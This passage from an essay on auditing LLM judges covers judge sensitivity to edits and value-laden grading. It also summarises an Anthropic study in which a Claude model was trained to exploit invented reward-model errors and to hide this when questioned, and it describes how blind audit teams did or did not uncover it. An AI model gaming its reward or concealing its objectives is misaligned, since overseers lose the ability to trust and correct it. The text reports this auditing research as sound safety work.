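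The judges changed their verdicts on only 31.9% of relevant edits. Llama 4 Scout would have tied for first place in an audit that tested only irrelevant edits, although it kept its verdict on more than nine in ten relevant ones. The score S + R − 1, which is similar to Youden's J, is 0 for a judge that never changes its verdict and for one that always does. The average judge scores 0.26, and Llama 4 Scout scores 0.07.

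All seven judges detected wider scope more often than stronger wording. They did worst when a hedge such as "may" was removed, changing their verdicts only 21% of the time. A model trained on such verdicts could usually drop its hedges without lowering its score, and if the judge also marks down hesitant wording, overclaiming would raise the score.

The study didn't include the strongest current models, which might do much better. Requiring a high S also lowers R. Some judges used so few different grades that a small change in their assessment may not have shown. According to the study's abstract, asking a model for accuracy affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but the researchers did not measure this.

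Chen, Chen and colleagues also showed why agreement with existing human labels can't replace this test. A simple program using only features such as length and punctuation predicted 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without responding to the content.

Paired edits let an auditor work directly in the target domain, since a short story or a research plan is as easy to edit as a scientific claim. The auditor has to assume that the edit changes only what it is meant to change, and that people can agree on whether the change matters. The second assumption failed for edits that added length, so the study's figures for S don't cover length bias.

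### Planting a bias to test the audit

Even a careful audit can miss a bias without the auditor knowing. Researchers can plant a bias in a model to measure what auditors miss, just as they plant mistakes in a piece of work to test a judge.

Anthropic researchers organised such a test in 2025. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, describe how they trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the errors of reward models:

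1. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. An LLM wrote documents that described these errors as real findings, and the researchers trained the model on them.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with examples and then with rewards. They held out the other five.
3. They trained it not to reveal what it was doing when questioned.

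The model also began to exploit the five held-out errors, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. It even exploited new errors described in a news article in its prompt. It had evidently learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models were said to favour. If a model trained on AI feedback had this tendency, it could exploit biases of its judge that never affected its own rewards.

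Four teams who knew nothing about this training then looked for problems in the model and what caused them. To succeed, a team had to explain that the model was exploiting errors in reward models and identify more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | Access | Hours of work until the key discovery | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
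| 3 | Same, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | over 70 | No |

The three successful teams all found the documents about reward models, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts they received. Team 1 used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into recognisable features. When the team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", one of the active features was about reward-model errors. Team 3 wrote the start of the model's answer so that it seemed about to list things it should not mention. Some completions mentioned reward models and an invented Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning, using Team 1's sentence, would also have found the documents.

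Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. This suggests that an outside auditor who can only talk to a model is at a serious disadvantage, but this was a single team, and it had less time for the second part of the audit.

The three successes are weak evidence of how reliable such audits are. If each team had only a 37% chance of success, all three would still succeed about one time in 20 ($0.37^3 \approx 0.05$). The teams weren't fully independent either, because Teams 1 and 2 had started as one team, which the organisers split after one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. All three teams looked for the same planted objective, so the audits tested only one bias.

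An unplanned bias could be much harder to find than a planted one. It might come from small tendencies in millions of training examples, with no document describing it that a keyword search could find. Marks and colleagues also trained on the documents in a separate late phase, which may have made the planted objective easier to detect. On the other hand, nobody trains a model to conceal an ordinary length bias. Finding a planted bias therefore shows that an audit can work, but the success rate doesn't carry over to unplanned biases. Failure is more informative, because auditors who miss a planted bias have little reason to trust a clean result on a similar unplanned one.

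A developer could make the test more realistic by training copies of the judge on slightly biased verdicts, with no text that states the bias. Copies with a weak, medium and strong bias would show how large a bias has to be before auditors notice it. Some copies should have no planted bias, to measure false alarms. Anthropic's game couldn't measure how often auditors would report a nonexistent hidden objective, because all four teams received the altered model.

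### Questions of value

Suppose an auditor writes pairs of essays for and against legalising assisted dying, matched as closely as possible in length, style and quality of argument, and the judge picks the essay in favour 70% of the time. In a survey, 60% of people in one country favour legalisation, compared with 35% in another. The judge's 70% is 10 points above support in the first country and 35 points above support in the second.

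Both figures are useful facts about the judge, but neither shows whether assisted dying should be legal. A judge that picked each side half the time wouldn't be neutral in every sense either, since someone who thinks one side is clearly right would see that as a mistake. It also isn't obvious that a judge for the first country should pick the essay in favour 60% of the time, because people there might prefer a judge that treats both positions equally, whatever their own views.

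Real groups can also disagree like this. In Findeis and colleagues' study, two sets of voters disagreed about putting neutrality ahead of information. A judge halfway between them would look biased against neutrality by one group's standard and in favour of it by the other's.

Experts can't settle a question of value the way a physician can settle a question about a dose. Moral philosophers can identify bad arguments, but they may still disagree about whether to accept a good argument's conclusion. Waiting for a majority to form doesn't settle the question either, because the majority could be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, but calling a judgement flawed requires a standard of what is right, and people dispute that standard on questions of value.

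Some parts of the question have answers. Whether legalisation elsewhere led to pressure on disabled patients is partly a matter of fact, so an auditor can check whether the judge accepts weak evidence more readily from one side. The auditor can also submit pairs of texts that differ only in the author's name or nationality, which almost everyone would consider irrelevant, and check whether the verdict changes.

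The hard cases are those where people disagree about what is irrelevant. Reversing an essay's conclusion while keeping the argument equally good shouldn't affect the grade if the judge is grading the quality of the argument, but the conclusion may matter more than anything else if the judge is picking the better advice. The same disagreement can arise even over scientific claims. In one batch of 46 edits from Chen, Chen and colleagues' study, most of which added a descriptive detail to a scientific claim, one annotator thought 32 edits changed how much the text claimed, while the other two thought almost none did. The instructions didn't cover this point, and more annotators would only have shown which reading was more popular.

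Someone has to decide what the judge should reward before an auditor can test whether the judge rewards it. On questions of value, the developer can at least publish that criterion and name the group whose views served as the reference, so people with other values can see what the auditor compared the judge with.
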